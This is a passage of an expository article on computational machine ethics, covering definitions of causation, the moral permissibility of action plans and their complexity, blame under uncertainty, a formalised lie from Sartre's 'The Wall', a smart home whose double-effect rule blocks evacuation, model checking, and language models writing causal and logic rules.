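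Passing this test is weak evidence for the definition, as noted in the paper, because a definition that always made the last real action the primary cause would pass too. "Primary" also does not mean "most responsible". The burst pipe was just as necessary as the cooling failure, since without it the core would have been at only 555 degrees after 26 seconds. The cooling failure is primary because it came second, and if the order had been reversed, the burst pipe would have been primary. The paper leaves indirect causes and outcomes that combine several conditions for later work.

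The definitions still disagree about a railway case, among other examples. An engineer flips a switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when it would have anyway. Suppose that five people are standing on the line beyond that point and the train kills them. The engineer did not cause their deaths by the but-for test, but did by the NESS definition, because flipping the switch put the train on the track along which it reached them. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives either answer, depending on how we model the tracks. If one variable represents which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause. If each track has its own variable, we can hold "the train is on the left-hand track" at false while supposing the switch was not flipped. The train is then on neither track and the five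 survive, so the engineer counts as a cause of their deaths.

Researchers have no agreed way to settle such disputes. Halpern writes in the 2015 paper that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. People propose a definition, test it on a few stories and revise it when it gives an answer they dislike. For a moral program, the useful definition may also vary with the rule. A ban on causing death needs a definition under which neither of two killers escapes blame because the other's act was enough. Applying a rule that weighs good effects against bad ones also requires knowing what would have happened anyway.

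## Plans of many steps and uncertain outcomes

Almost every verdict so far has concerned a single choice whose results a program could fully work out. Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and whether one step does harm may depend on a later step. They also act on beliefs that may be false. Rules written for a single act with known results don't carry over easily to either situation. A utilitarian rule applied to each action separately would forbid any step that lowers utility now, even if it led to a larger gain later. And a rule based on consequences has to specify whether it covers those the agent expected or those that occurred.

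### Judging a whole plan

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends principles of the kind used in HERA to plans produced by planning software. Its descriptions resemble an action language in which automatic events, such as the movement of a tram, happen at fixed times. Every fact and action has a utility, and the value of a plan is the total utility of the facts that hold when it ends.

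The plan for the switch case has one step, `pull`, which moves a lever from right to left at moment 0. The tram runs onto the left track at moment 1 and kills the man there at moment 2. As in HERA's model, the plan scores 4 and doing nothing scores −4.

To find out whether a plan causes a harm, the program leaves out some of the steps and simulates the rest. If an omission makes a later step impossible, the program skips that step too. The do-no-harm principle permits a plan only if every harm in its final state would still be there whichever steps the agent left out. If the agent leaves out `pull`, the man lives, so the principle forbids the plan.

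The program has to test leaving out combinations of steps as well as single steps. Suppose a robot opens two gas taps, either of which would fill the room. The room stays safe only if both steps are left out. Or suppose the robot bandages a bleeding patient and later takes the bandage off. The patient ends up bleeding, just as if the robot had done nothing, so comparing the plan with inaction would reveal no harm. But leaving out only the removal would have kept the wound covered, so the principle forbids the plan. Lindner and colleagues contrast this with a rule that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994, which accepts any harm already present at the start.

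The differences between the principles are clearer in a longer plan. Suppose a care robot has to give a resident medicine from a locked cabinet, and a visiting child will later swallow some pills if the cabinet is left open. A plan scores 5 if the resident is treated and −5 if not, plus 4 if the child is well and −4 if the child is ill. No step is good or bad in itself, and the robot's only goal is that the resident gets treated. Doing nothing scores −5 + 4 = −1. Unlocking the cabinet, taking the medicine and giving it to the resident scores 5 − 4 = 1. Adding a fourth step, locking the cabinet again, raises the score to 9.

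| Principle | What it requires | Do nothing | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no step is bad in itself | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Utilitarian | no reachable outcome has a higher total | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Do no harm | leaving out steps would not avoid any harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Asimov | no possible plan would avoid any harm | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
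| No harm as a means | no harm helps to achieve the goal | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | harmless means, good goal, neutral steps, total above zero | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

The Asimov principle takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The principle permits no plan in either trolley case, because for each death there is some plan that would have avoided it.

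The doctrine of double effect permits the robot to leave the cabinet open, because the child's illness is a side effect, the total is above zero, and this version of the doctrine doesn't involve comparing the plan with alternatives. A defender could reply that nobody has a proportionately grave reason for permitting a harm that one more step would prevent. To capture this, the program would have to compare the plan with others, as it does under the utilitarian principle.

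To decide whether a harm is a means, the program must also test combinations of deletions. It deletes the harmful effect from some of the steps that produce it and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to see an object in a room lit by a lamp and a candle, and the object stays visible unless the program deletes the light from both. But deleting every occurrence of an effect isn't always right. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing one press changes whether the lamp ends up on, but removing both doesn't.

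A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still use a harm as a means. For example, the man on the bridge may have swallowed a slow poison that will kill him within the hour. He would die even without the push, so the test permits pushing him, but the plan still uses his death on the track to stop the train.

Because only the final state counts, a robot may hurt someone as long as it heals them before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to prevent this by adding a fact, such as "this person has been hurt", that stays true once it becomes true.

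### How hard a plan is to check

The amount of computation depends on what the program has to search through.

| Principle | Complexity of checking a plan | What the program searches |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | polynomial time | the steps of the plan, once each |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete | combinations of steps to leave out |
| No harm as a means, double effect | co-NP-complete | combinations of effects to delete |
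| Utilitarian, Asimov | PSPACE-complete | everything the agent could have done |

For a co-NP-complete principle, it is easy to confirm that a plan is forbidden. If someone names the right steps to leave out, one simulation can show that the harm disappears. There is no such quick check for confirming that a plan is permitted. In the worst case, the number of combinations of steps to check doubles with every step, so a plan of 30 steps has over a billion. Lindner and colleagues prove that do-no-harm is co-NP-complete by translating a standard hard problem into a plan. The problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Carrying out a step stands for "true" and leaving it out for "false", and the agent can avoid the harm only with a pattern of steps that satisfies the formula.

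PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time, and computer scientists believe they are harder still. The proof for the utilitarian principle starts with any planning problem and gives the agent one unit of utility for a trivial action and another for solving the problem. A plan that consists only of the trivial action is permissible exactly when the problem has no solution. So a program that could always judge such a one-step plan could also determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

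Double effect is thus easier to check than the utilitarian rule, even though it has five conditions and the utilitarian rule fits in a sentence. It is easier because it ignores alternatives, which is also why it permitted the open cabinet. These are worst-case results, though. A household plan of ten steps has only 1,024 combinations, and if a robot's planner already guarantees the highest total, the utilitarian verdict needs no extra computation. *Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2020 journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, with the same two aims of extending the principles to plans and measuring the complexity.

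### Several agents and simultaneous actions

Leaving out steps tests only the planning agent's actions and holds everyone else's fixed. *Éthique et causalité* (Bourgne, 2023) gives the example of three factories that each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. If one company runs all three, its plan fails the do-no-harm test, because leaving out two discharges keeps the river at 60 litres. If three companies run one each, every company's plan passes, because the other two still pour in 120 litres. Under the NESS test, each discharge is a cause whoever owns the factories, because any two discharges are enough to make the river toxic and one alone is not.

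Bourgne uses the example to illustrate actual causation in a talk that also presents ACE (action, causality, ethics), the successor to the four-layer framework of Berreby and colleagues. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), by Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia, presents ACE as a way to assess plans as well as single actions. ACE keeps the earlier framework's action and causal models but combines its models of the Good and the Right into one ethical model. The action model allows multiple agents and simultaneous actions. It also records the time of each action, so the program can forbid an action at one time and permit it at another.

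The 2021 paper also presents this action model as a way to represent omissions precisely, and simultaneous actions matter for this. If people could do only one thing at a time, throwing a rope to a drowning child would be a reason for not phoning for help, but it does not excuse someone who could have done both at once.

In the definition of cause that Sarmiento and colleagues developed for ACE, a causal chain stops when it reaches an agent's action. Under this definition, the last step of the care robot's three-step plan, giving the medicine, causes the resident's treatment, and the first step, unlocking the cabinet, causes the child's illness. The steps score −4, 0 and 5, so a rule that weighed benefits against harms one step at a time would forbid unlocking the cabinet. The resident would then go without medicine, although the plan as a whole scores 1.

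ACE also assumes that outcomes are certain. Sarmiento and colleagues call agents' beliefs fundamental for getting from causation to responsibility, but leave them out of their paper.

### Blame when the outcome is uncertain

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who define intention by asking whether the agent would still act if an outcome were guaranteed, also define a degree of blameworthiness. It depends on how much an act raises the probability of a harm and on what it would have cost to avoid this. Let *a* be the act, *a′* an alternative and *c* the expected cost of each. Then

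*δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))*

*blame(a, a′) = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N*

*N* is larger than any of the costs. The larger it is, the less the cost of an alternative excuses the agent. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* is the highest value over all alternatives.

Suppose a doctor prescribes drug A, which has a 30% chance of damaging the patient's kidneys and a cost of 5. Drug B would have had a 10% chance of damaging them and a cost of 25. Giving no drug would have carried no risk to the kidneys, but its cost would have been 95 because the illness would have gone untreated.

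| Alternative to drug A | Increase in risk | Blame if *N* = 100 | Blame if *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 |
| No drug | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 |

Raising *N* from 100 to 1,000 raises the degree from 0.16 to 0.273 and changes the doctor's fault from not having chosen drug B to having treated the patient at all. The definition does not determine *N*, so somebody has to choose it.

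The degree of blameworthiness is the same whether or not the patient's kidneys fail. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame can also apply before the outcome is known, but it averages degrees of responsibility, so it needs a definition of actual cause. Comparing probabilities requires no such definition, but it has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the speaker factory on the lake is certain that the medicine factory will pollute the water, starting production adds nothing to the risk, and its degree of blameworthiness is 0. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of this, starting production increases the risk by 0.9.

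Repeated risks are also a problem when a program judges each decision separately. If a robot takes a 1% risk of injuring someone each day, each decision increases the risk by only 0.01 and would pass any reasonable threshold. But if the risks are independent, the robot has a 63% chance of injuring somebody within a hundred days. To detect this, a program has to assess the policy of taking the risk every day.

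### Learning what is good, and learning to avoid blame

A robot may know what its actions will cause but not what people value. Lindner and colleagues represent this uncertainty in HERA with a set of causal models that differ only in their utilities, and they assign each model a probability. They borrow the example Cake or Death, in which a robot does not know whether it ought to bake a cake or kill three people. The cake is worth 1 or −1 and the deaths 3 or −3, which gives four models. The robot initially gives each a probability of 0.25.

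The robot then learns from people's reactions. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that these probabilities are reversed for disapproval. When it sees someone praise a cake, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of the two models in which cakes are good to 0.4 each and lower those of the other two to 0.1 each. After it sees someone disapprove of a death, the probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64. For each principle, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which that principle permits an action.

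| Belief that the action is permissible | At the start | After praise for a cake | After disapproval of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Praise for the cake makes no difference to the utilitarian robot, because whether baking is best depends entirely on whether deaths are good. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether people with utilitarian views also learn less from such praise. But the result comes from counting models and ignoring the amounts at stake. A robot that maximised expected utility would already prefer baking after the praise, since the expected value of the cake would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and that of the deaths would be 0.

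The 2017 paper covers only uncertainty about values and leaves uncertainty about causes and intentions for later. A robot may also lose some goodwill by admitting uncertainty. Lindner lists a pilot study with Hanna Stellmach in which 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. Participants who did not already know the dilemma tended to blame the robot more for the same decision when it said it was unsure.

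In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) shows how such a program can learn to do wrong from an ordinary reward, and proposes penalising it only for harms it actually causes. In the paper's example, Albert can camp at a safe site or at an unsafe one that is easier to reach, where his campfire will burn down the forest. A pyromaniac will burn it down anyway.

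| | Ordinary reward | Penalty only for a fire that Albert causes |
|---|---|---|
| Don't camp | −100 | 0 |
| Camp safely | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 |
| Camp unsafely | 20 − 100 = −80 | 20 − 100 = −80 |

With the ordinary reward, the program learns to camp unsafely. The but-for test would not help, because the forest burns whatever Albert does. Herlau uses an older version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which allows us to suppose that the pyromaniac does nothing. Unsafe camping then determines whether the forest burns, so it counts as a cause. He considers the practical differences between such definitions tiny, but under Halpern's 2015 version Albert's fire would be only part of a cause, as with the two factories that start together.

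The program also has to learn which causes it can influence. If Albert burns down the forest at once, the episode ends before the pyromaniac attacks. Over many trials, the pyromaniac therefore attacks less often when Albert camps unsafely, and a program that relied on frequencies would wrongly infer that it controls him. Herlau bases blame on time instead. Roughly, an agent's blame for an event is the proportion by which its action shortens the expected wait for that event, compared with the action that would delay it most. An action that cuts the expected wait from ten steps to two has a blame of 0.8. Unsafe camping does not shorten the wait for the pyromaniac's attack, so it carries no blame for that attack.

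In experiments on this one toy problem, the program learned to avoid causing the harm. The programmer still supplied the causal model, and the program learned only how its behaviour affected the model's variables.

### A lie that turned out to be true

In all these cases, the agent at least considers what might happen, but an agent with a false belief may give no weight to what actually follows. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's 1939 story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists interrogate Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He tells them that Ramon is in Madrid and, when they press him, that Ramon is at the cemetery. Ramon is in fact there, and the Falangists kill him.

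The program holds two lists of facts, one for what Pablo believes and one for what is true. They disagree on two points. Pablo is wrong about where Ramon is, and he thinks that his interrogators would find Madrid credible when they would not. A single set of causal rules applies to both lists. With the names simplified, three of the rules are:

```
search(L)    :- says(L), credible(L).
ramon_dies   :- search(L), ramon_at(L).
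pablo_harmed :- search(L), not ramon_at(L), not escaped.
```

If the Falangists leave to search Madrid, Pablo gets a chance to escape. A killing has a utility of −4, and any other harm has a utility of −3. Running the rules on Pablo's beliefs gives the expected outcome, and running them on the true facts gives the actual outcome.

| What Pablo says | What he expects | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
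| The family's house | Ramon dies: −4 | the house is empty, Pablo comes to harm: −3 |
| The cemetery | Ramon is not there, Pablo comes to harm: −3 | Ramon dies: −4 |
| Madrid, followed by an escape | nobody comes to harm: 0 | nobody believes him, Pablo comes to harm: −3 |

The last entry relies on the paper's list of events, which includes harm to Pablo if his interrogators do not believe his answer. By these rules, if Pablo had told them what he believed to be true, he would have accidentally saved Ramon.

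Icard and colleagues use the story to revisit a dispute from the 1790s. Benjamin Constant held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, which a murderer looking for a victim does not. Immanuel Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. He added that liars are answerable for the harm that follows from their lies, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true. The program gives these verdicts on the two lies:

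| Rule | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: never lie | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie only to someone with no right to the truth | permitted | permitted |
| Lie only if honesty would lead to something worse | permitted | permitted |
| Best expected outcome | permitted, with the escape | forbidden |
| Best actual outcome | permitted | forbidden |

The cemetery lie is impermissible by expected outcome only because Pablo has a better option. When Icard and colleagues assess each lie separately, assuming that nothing better is available, both are permissible by this standard. When the program compares complete decisions, including silence and escape, only the Madrid lie combined with the escape is permissible. The cemetery lie is impermissible by actual outcome in both cases because Ramon dies.

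The paper's account of duty also bans enabling a killing. An honest answer breaks that ban, because Pablo expects it to lead to Ramon's death, and a dishonest one breaks the ban on lying. So when Pablo must say something, duty forbids every answer. By the paper's rules, silence breaks neither ban, even though Pablo expects to suffer for it, because neither ban concerns harm to himself. The second lie gets Ramon killed, but it does not break the ban on enabling a killing, because Pablo did not expect this.

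Icard and colleagues change the story in two ways without changing the rules. In one variant, the interrogators actually find Madrid credible, so they leave for the distant city and Pablo escapes. Pablo already believed they would find it credible, so the expected outcomes and the verdict are the same as before. The paper nevertheless presents this variant as a case where expected outcome disagrees with Constant's view, because it favours Madrid over the cemetery while both exceptions to honesty allow either lie. The actual outcomes do change. Madrid with the escape now scores 0 in reality as well and is the only best option, whereas previously it tied with the honest answer at −3.

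In the other variant, the questioner is a good friend who has a private motive for killing Ramon but is not a murderer by nature. Pablo tells him that Ramon is in the cemetery. No fact in the program now marks the questioner as a murderer, so the exception for people with no right to the truth does not apply, and the lie is impermissible under that rule. The exception based on consequences still permits it, because Pablo expects an honest answer to get Ramon killed. Constant would probably have been surprised that a man who intends to kill keeps his right to the truth, but the program withdraws that right based on the label `murderer` rather than on what the questioner is about to do.

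The framework combines the two modelling traditions. As in a structural causal model, outside facts and decisions determine all the events, and no event may depend on itself, so each combination of facts and decisions has exactly one outcome. Icard and colleagues write these dependencies as answer set programming rules, and the solver lists Pablo's options as it does for the event-calculus programs. New choices, such as the escape, can also become available during the story, which is not possible in HERA because its list of options is fixed.

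The framework leaves out much of what each tradition offers on causation. It has no test for actual causes and adds up all the events that follow from a decision. The rules record who provoked a killing by including the informant's name in the event, which in full is "X kills Z on Y's information". If another prisoner had also named the cemetery, the rules would derive two killings of Ramon, one for each informant, and score his death as −8.

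In the program, Pablo must also believe each statement to be either true or false. The program treats anything missing from his list of beliefs as something he believes false, so it cannot represent a prisoner who has no idea where Ramon is and names a place at random. It also cannot yet revise a plan that fails. Pablo plans to escape while the Falangists are searching Madrid, but they never go there, and Icard and colleagues leave such mismatches between plan and reality for future work.

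### As foreseen or as it turns out

If Ramon had stayed at his family's house, the same words from Pablo, spoken with the same beliefs, would have saved his life. A rule based on actual outcomes permits or forbids the lie depending on where Ramon went. Pablo also couldn't use this rule to decide what to say, because he would need to know where Ramon was. A program that has to choose an act should therefore judge it by expected outcomes.

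Bourgne distinguishes this task from checking a decision afterwards, which ethical programs can also do. Actual outcomes are useful for such checks because a gap between what an agent expected and what happened points to a false belief. Herlau's program also learns from actual outcomes, since each penalty depends on what the agent caused in that trial, but its next choice can be based only on the expectations it has learned. Kolker and colleagues' procedure for Hal and his insulin takes hindsight into account in advance, but only where Hal could have foreseen the better outcome.

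Judging agents by their expectations excuses carelessness. If a care robot leaves the cabinet open because it believes, without checking, that no child is visiting, it expects no harm. Every rule based on its beliefs will then treat a child's illness as bad luck. Chockler and Halpern avoid this by defining blame in terms of what the agent should have expected. A program like the one for *The Wall* could do the same with a third list of facts, containing what a careful person in Pablo's position would believe. The existing rules could run on that list unchanged, but someone would have to decide what to put in it.

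## How much the verdict depends on the person who writes the model

The person who writes the model chooses the variables, the causal links and the utilities, and any of these choices can reverse a verdict. Swapping helpfulness for the right to life moved act utilitarianism from Gamma to Alpha, and HERA forbids the lie to Mr Smith only because the modeller made his false belief slightly bad. Berreby and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". Their rules do produce verdicts that nobody typed in, such as the ban on throwing the switch when the side track loops back.

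With a textbook dilemma, the modeller knows the usual answer and can keep adjusting the model until the program gives it. Someone who builds a robot or a smart home has to describe situations whose verdicts nobody has worked out yet.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that could switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave. It ran on Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and it applied the doctrine of double effect. If a fire broke out after dark, they expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate its occupants. It refused. With the names shortened, their simplified model is:

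```
lights_on   := turn_lights_on
can_see     := lights_on ∨ daylight
leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ can_see
safe        := leave_house ∨ ¬danger
```

Being safe has a utility of 10. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because they use resources. Juno considers every combination of the two actions. During a fire at night, the combinations compare as follows.

| Option | Result | Total | Total above zero? | Free of harmful means? |
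|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | nobody gets out | 0 | no | yes |
| Lights only | people can see but stay | −1 | no | yes |
| Evacuation only | nobody can see the way out | 0 | no | yes |
| Lights and evacuation | everyone gets out | 9 | yes | no |

The last option fails because of the but-for test. If we set `lights_on` to false, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of their safety. Because the lights being on has negative utility and safety has positive utility, the program classifies the lights as a harm used as a means. As with the lie to Mr Smith, the size of the benefit makes no difference, so the option would still be impermissible if safety were worth ten million. No option passes both tests. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021) that Juno does nothing when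 it finds no permissible action.

The printed model has two more faults, which Dennis and Fisher do not discuss. It lists the lights being on as an intended result of switching them on, although the rule forbids intending anything bad. It also lists leaving the house as the only intended result of an evacuation. The rule requires the agent to intend something good, and leaving has no utility of its own, so the model as printed would forbid evacuation at noon too. Naming safety as the aim of both actions fixes these two faults but not the earlier problem with the lights.

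The verdict went wrong because the modellers attached the −1 to the light rather than to the electricity, under a rule that forbids even the smallest harm as a means. It is still hard to say exactly where the main fault lay. All four equations are true, hardly anyone would deny that safety is good and using electricity slightly bad, and the program applied double effect just as its designers had written it. Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully grasped the conditions of double effect. The four people who first presented Juno, two of whom had also designed HERA, could not agree on a repair.

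Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the light:

```
electricity_used := lights_on
```

The −1 moves to the new variable, `electricity_used`. Setting it to false leaves the lights on and everyone still gets out, so the electricity use is a side effect. The total is still 9, and the house is permitted to evacuate. The 2021 paper had already put the −1 on electricity in one of its examples.

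This works, but the same split excuses pushing the man off the bridge if the modeller gives the collision and the death separate variables. Most people would accept the split for electricity but reject it for the man. They would have a moral reason, because the collision is something the bystander does to a person. The equations don't include that reason, so the modeller has to supply it.

One could instead set the utility of `lights_on` to 0 during a fire. Dennis and colleagues similarly give leaving the house a small penalty, which their system drops when there is a fire. But such exceptions help only in situations someone has foreseen. In Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, being able to see is worth 2 in some contexts. With that value, double effect would forbid turning on a lamp to read by, because the light has a utility of -1 and is a means to seeing.

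The designer could also change the principle so that it ignores trivial harms, or counts only harms to a person. The second version seems closer to the cases the doctrine was made for, such as killing in self-defence, but it needs a record of who is affected, like the one Lindner and Bentzen added for Kant. Another option is to replace double effect here with the utilitarian rule, under which the house is evacuated because that option has a total of 9.

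A resident could read the equations, the two utilities and the principle, agree with each, and still not notice that together they lead the system to keep everyone inside a burning house. Dennis and Fisher present this case as a refutation of some researchers' claim that such a system is correct by construction once the people it affects have approved its values.

### Inspecting and checking a model

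The case is also the best argument for explicit models. Dennis and Fisher could trace the refusal to one causal chain and propose a one-line repair. Lindner and Möllney's method for extracting reasons from HERA's formulas could explain the refusal with three facts: the lights being on is bad, safety is good, and the first causes the second. Most readers would see at once that something was wrong. There is much less evidence about how such explanations affect people in practice. Lindner and Stellmach's pilot study measured how much people blamed the robot and did not test whether an explanation helps someone find a mistake.

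An explanation also helps only after somebody has asked about the right case. Model checking can find cases nobody thought of, because it searches every course a program could take for one that breaks a stated requirement. Dennis and colleagues built Juno so that they could use model checking. A Juno agent starts from a default model and adjusts it to the context. In one of their examples, being able to see has a utility of 10 by default but 0 at night, when being awake has a utility of −1. Two contexts that can hold at the same time must not assign different utilities to the same thing, so the order of the adjustments does not matter.

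The test case is a home that can turn on the lights, evacuate people and switch on a games console to keep children quiet. The utilitarian agent switches on the console whenever noisy children disturb a parent who wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents, unless there is a fire. The Kantian agent does so only for the presents, because in the model children benefit from wrapped presents but not from a parent watching television. Switching on the console for the television would therefore use the children merely as a means.

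The requirement they checked was

*□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))*

The checker went through all combinations and sequences of contexts and proved that whenever either agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt an evacuation. The Kantian rule only forbids actions, however, and does not rank the ones it permits. On a quiet evening it would permit evacuating the house as well as turning on the lights, so the agent used the utilitarian rule to choose among the permitted actions. The proof for the Kantian agent therefore covers a mixture of the two rules. Dennis and colleagues report no such proof for double effect, and the 2024 model would have failed the check.

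When a requirement fails, the checker returns a counterexample, such as a fire at night. If residents change the settings themselves, for instance because their views on screen time have changed, the counterexample would warn them of a dangerous combination before it occurs.

Someone still has to choose the requirements, and meeting a poorly chosen one proves little. Juno also guarantees that it performs no action its ethical rule forbids, except the default of doing nothing. A house that did nothing during a fire would satisfy that guarantee. The fire requirement is better, but it requires only an attempt, so a house that told people to leave in total darkness would meet it.

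Dennis and Fisher separate checking whether a program follows its ethical theory from checking whether the theory and values are the right ones. As an example of the first, they cite a robot that had to keep a person away from danger while following Asimov's laws. The checker tried every way that the laws could rank two or three available tasks. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every alternative violated one of the first two. This showed that the robot followed Asimov's laws, but did not test whether those laws were the right ones.

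For the second kind, they describe scenarios with an agreed answer. For example, an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency may land on a public road only if no empty field is available, and the checker can test this rule for every combination of landing sites. The method helps little with the trolley problem, where people disagree about the answer. But many of the worst mistakes would be in cases where everyone agrees, and it is much easier to write "evacuate if there is a fire" than to foresee how the doctrine of double effect will apply to a light bulb.

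Better tools can also reduce the mistakes people make when writing the model. Dennis and colleagues found that users had trouble stating the goals of each action, as HERA's Kantian rule requires, because this meant understanding the whole causal network. With Juno, users therefore state only the goals of the system, and the tool computes which actions serve them. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) reports a user study in which planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time when they used its framework for moral requirements than when they modified the decision model directly.

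### Comparisons with human judgement

Pereira and Saptawijaya's program gave the same answers as most people on six trolley cases, but its programmers already knew those answers. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of stories in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* to test judgements about causes rather than about right and wrong. The original stories came from 30 papers reporting experiments with people, and the majority's answer counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues kept 133 of them, wrote 30 variants and had GPT-4o rewrite most of these in new settings, for a total of 1,093 stories.

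In one system, a language model reads a story and lists the events. For each possible cause, it then fills in a form that records whether it was an actual cause by Halpern's 2015 definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether the person acted knowingly. A fixed algorithm turns the completed form into a yes or a no.

In one story, Janet's job is to oil a machine, but she forgets. Kate works in another department and has no duty to oil it, but she knows how, notices that Janet hasn't done it and does nothing. The machine breaks down. Most respondents said that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. This fits McGrath's proposal that only omissions that break a norm are causes less well than it fits the rules of Berreby and colleagues, under which the neighbour with a full watering can also causes the plant's death.

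The language models identified the events 91% to 97% of the time, but the full system matched the majority's answer in only 65% to 72% of the stories. Most of the difficulty lay in filling in the form. The system did best with GPT-4, at 71.8%, compared with 63.8% when GPT-4 answered the question directly. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged only 65.75%, but a majority answer can reflect a split of 51 to 49, which nobody can reliably predict.

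The questions about norms and knowledge are a problem for anyone who wants a causal layer without ethics. Zhang and colleagues included them because psychologists have found that people are more inclined to call something a cause if it breaks a norm or the person involved knew what would follow. A program that uses the word "cause" as most people do probably can't keep its causal facts free of ethics.

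### Agents that have a job to do

A verdict on a story also doesn't cover the other work an agent does. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo tested five agents on 1,000 randomly generated rescue missions in a simulated 20-by-20 grid. Each agent had orders to rescue one particular victim out of five before a deadline, and could carry two people at once. Entering a hazardous area broke a rule and, in one version of the test, took six units of time instead of one.

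The amoral agent just followed its orders. The deontic agent followed them but avoided hazards. The utilitarian agent also picked up other victims nearby, and another agent combined this with avoiding hazards. The "dutiful" agent did both as well, but made a detour only if it could still save the assigned victim. The paper gives these success rates for the assigned rescue:

| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
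|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Obeying the rule about hazards helped with the assigned rescue in the first version and hurt in the second. The two versions differed only in one number, which the experimenters chose. The dutiful agent's advantage over the combined agent was less sensitive to that number. Without the extra time penalty, the combined agent completed 50.7% of its assigned rescues and saved 1.361 people per mission, while the dutiful agent saved 1.540. Neither agent entered a hazardous area.

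The utilitarian agent's results are less informative about utilitarianism than they seem. The agent scores a situation by adding 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracting 100 for each death, along with time and exposure to hazards. But it compares its present score only with the score just after it would pick up the extra victim. In the paper's illustration, it diverts to pick up Sheila and arrives too late to save John. If John's deadline passes after Sheila is on board, the comparison leaves out his death, which a utilitarian agent that scored whole missions would count.

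Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote the agents' rules specifically for victims, hazards and rescues, and say that other tasks would need new rules. They suggest using richer causal models to generate and evaluate alternatives. So these agents apply moral rules while carrying out a task, but they do not yet derive consequences from the kind of general description Berreby and colleagues wanted.

### Models written by language models

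A language model might take over the work of writing the description. In *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025), OpenAI's o1-preview wrote programs for 30 puzzles, many of them variations on the one in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river. The programs were in BC+, a later relative of the action languages B and C. The model named the fluents and actions, listed the relevant common-sense knowledge in English and translated it into rules. It then revised the program using the solver's output.

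| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran | 7 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Programs with the correct answer | 5 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Faults found by hand | 70 | 42 |

After revision, 11 programs ran but did not give the correct answer. Twenty-five of the 42 remaining faults were in the rules. Twelve were missing rules, eight misstated something in the puzzle, and five added restrictions the puzzle did not contain. In one puzzle, only one missionary and one cannibal could row, and the model added a rule that the two could not be in the boat together. Ishay and Lee found the faults fairly easy to correct. The river puzzles that failed needed about three corrections each.

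Newer models do much better. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) gave nine models an empty file, a solver and an hour to write a complete set of rules for answering questions about pictures and videos. One of the three tests used videos of colliding objects and included causal and counterfactual questions. Across all three tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had error rates of 2.5% to 4.2%, while GPT-5's was 27.6%. On questions about photographs, those first three models scored 92.8% to 98.8% without sample rules, compared with 77.5% for a set of rules written by people.

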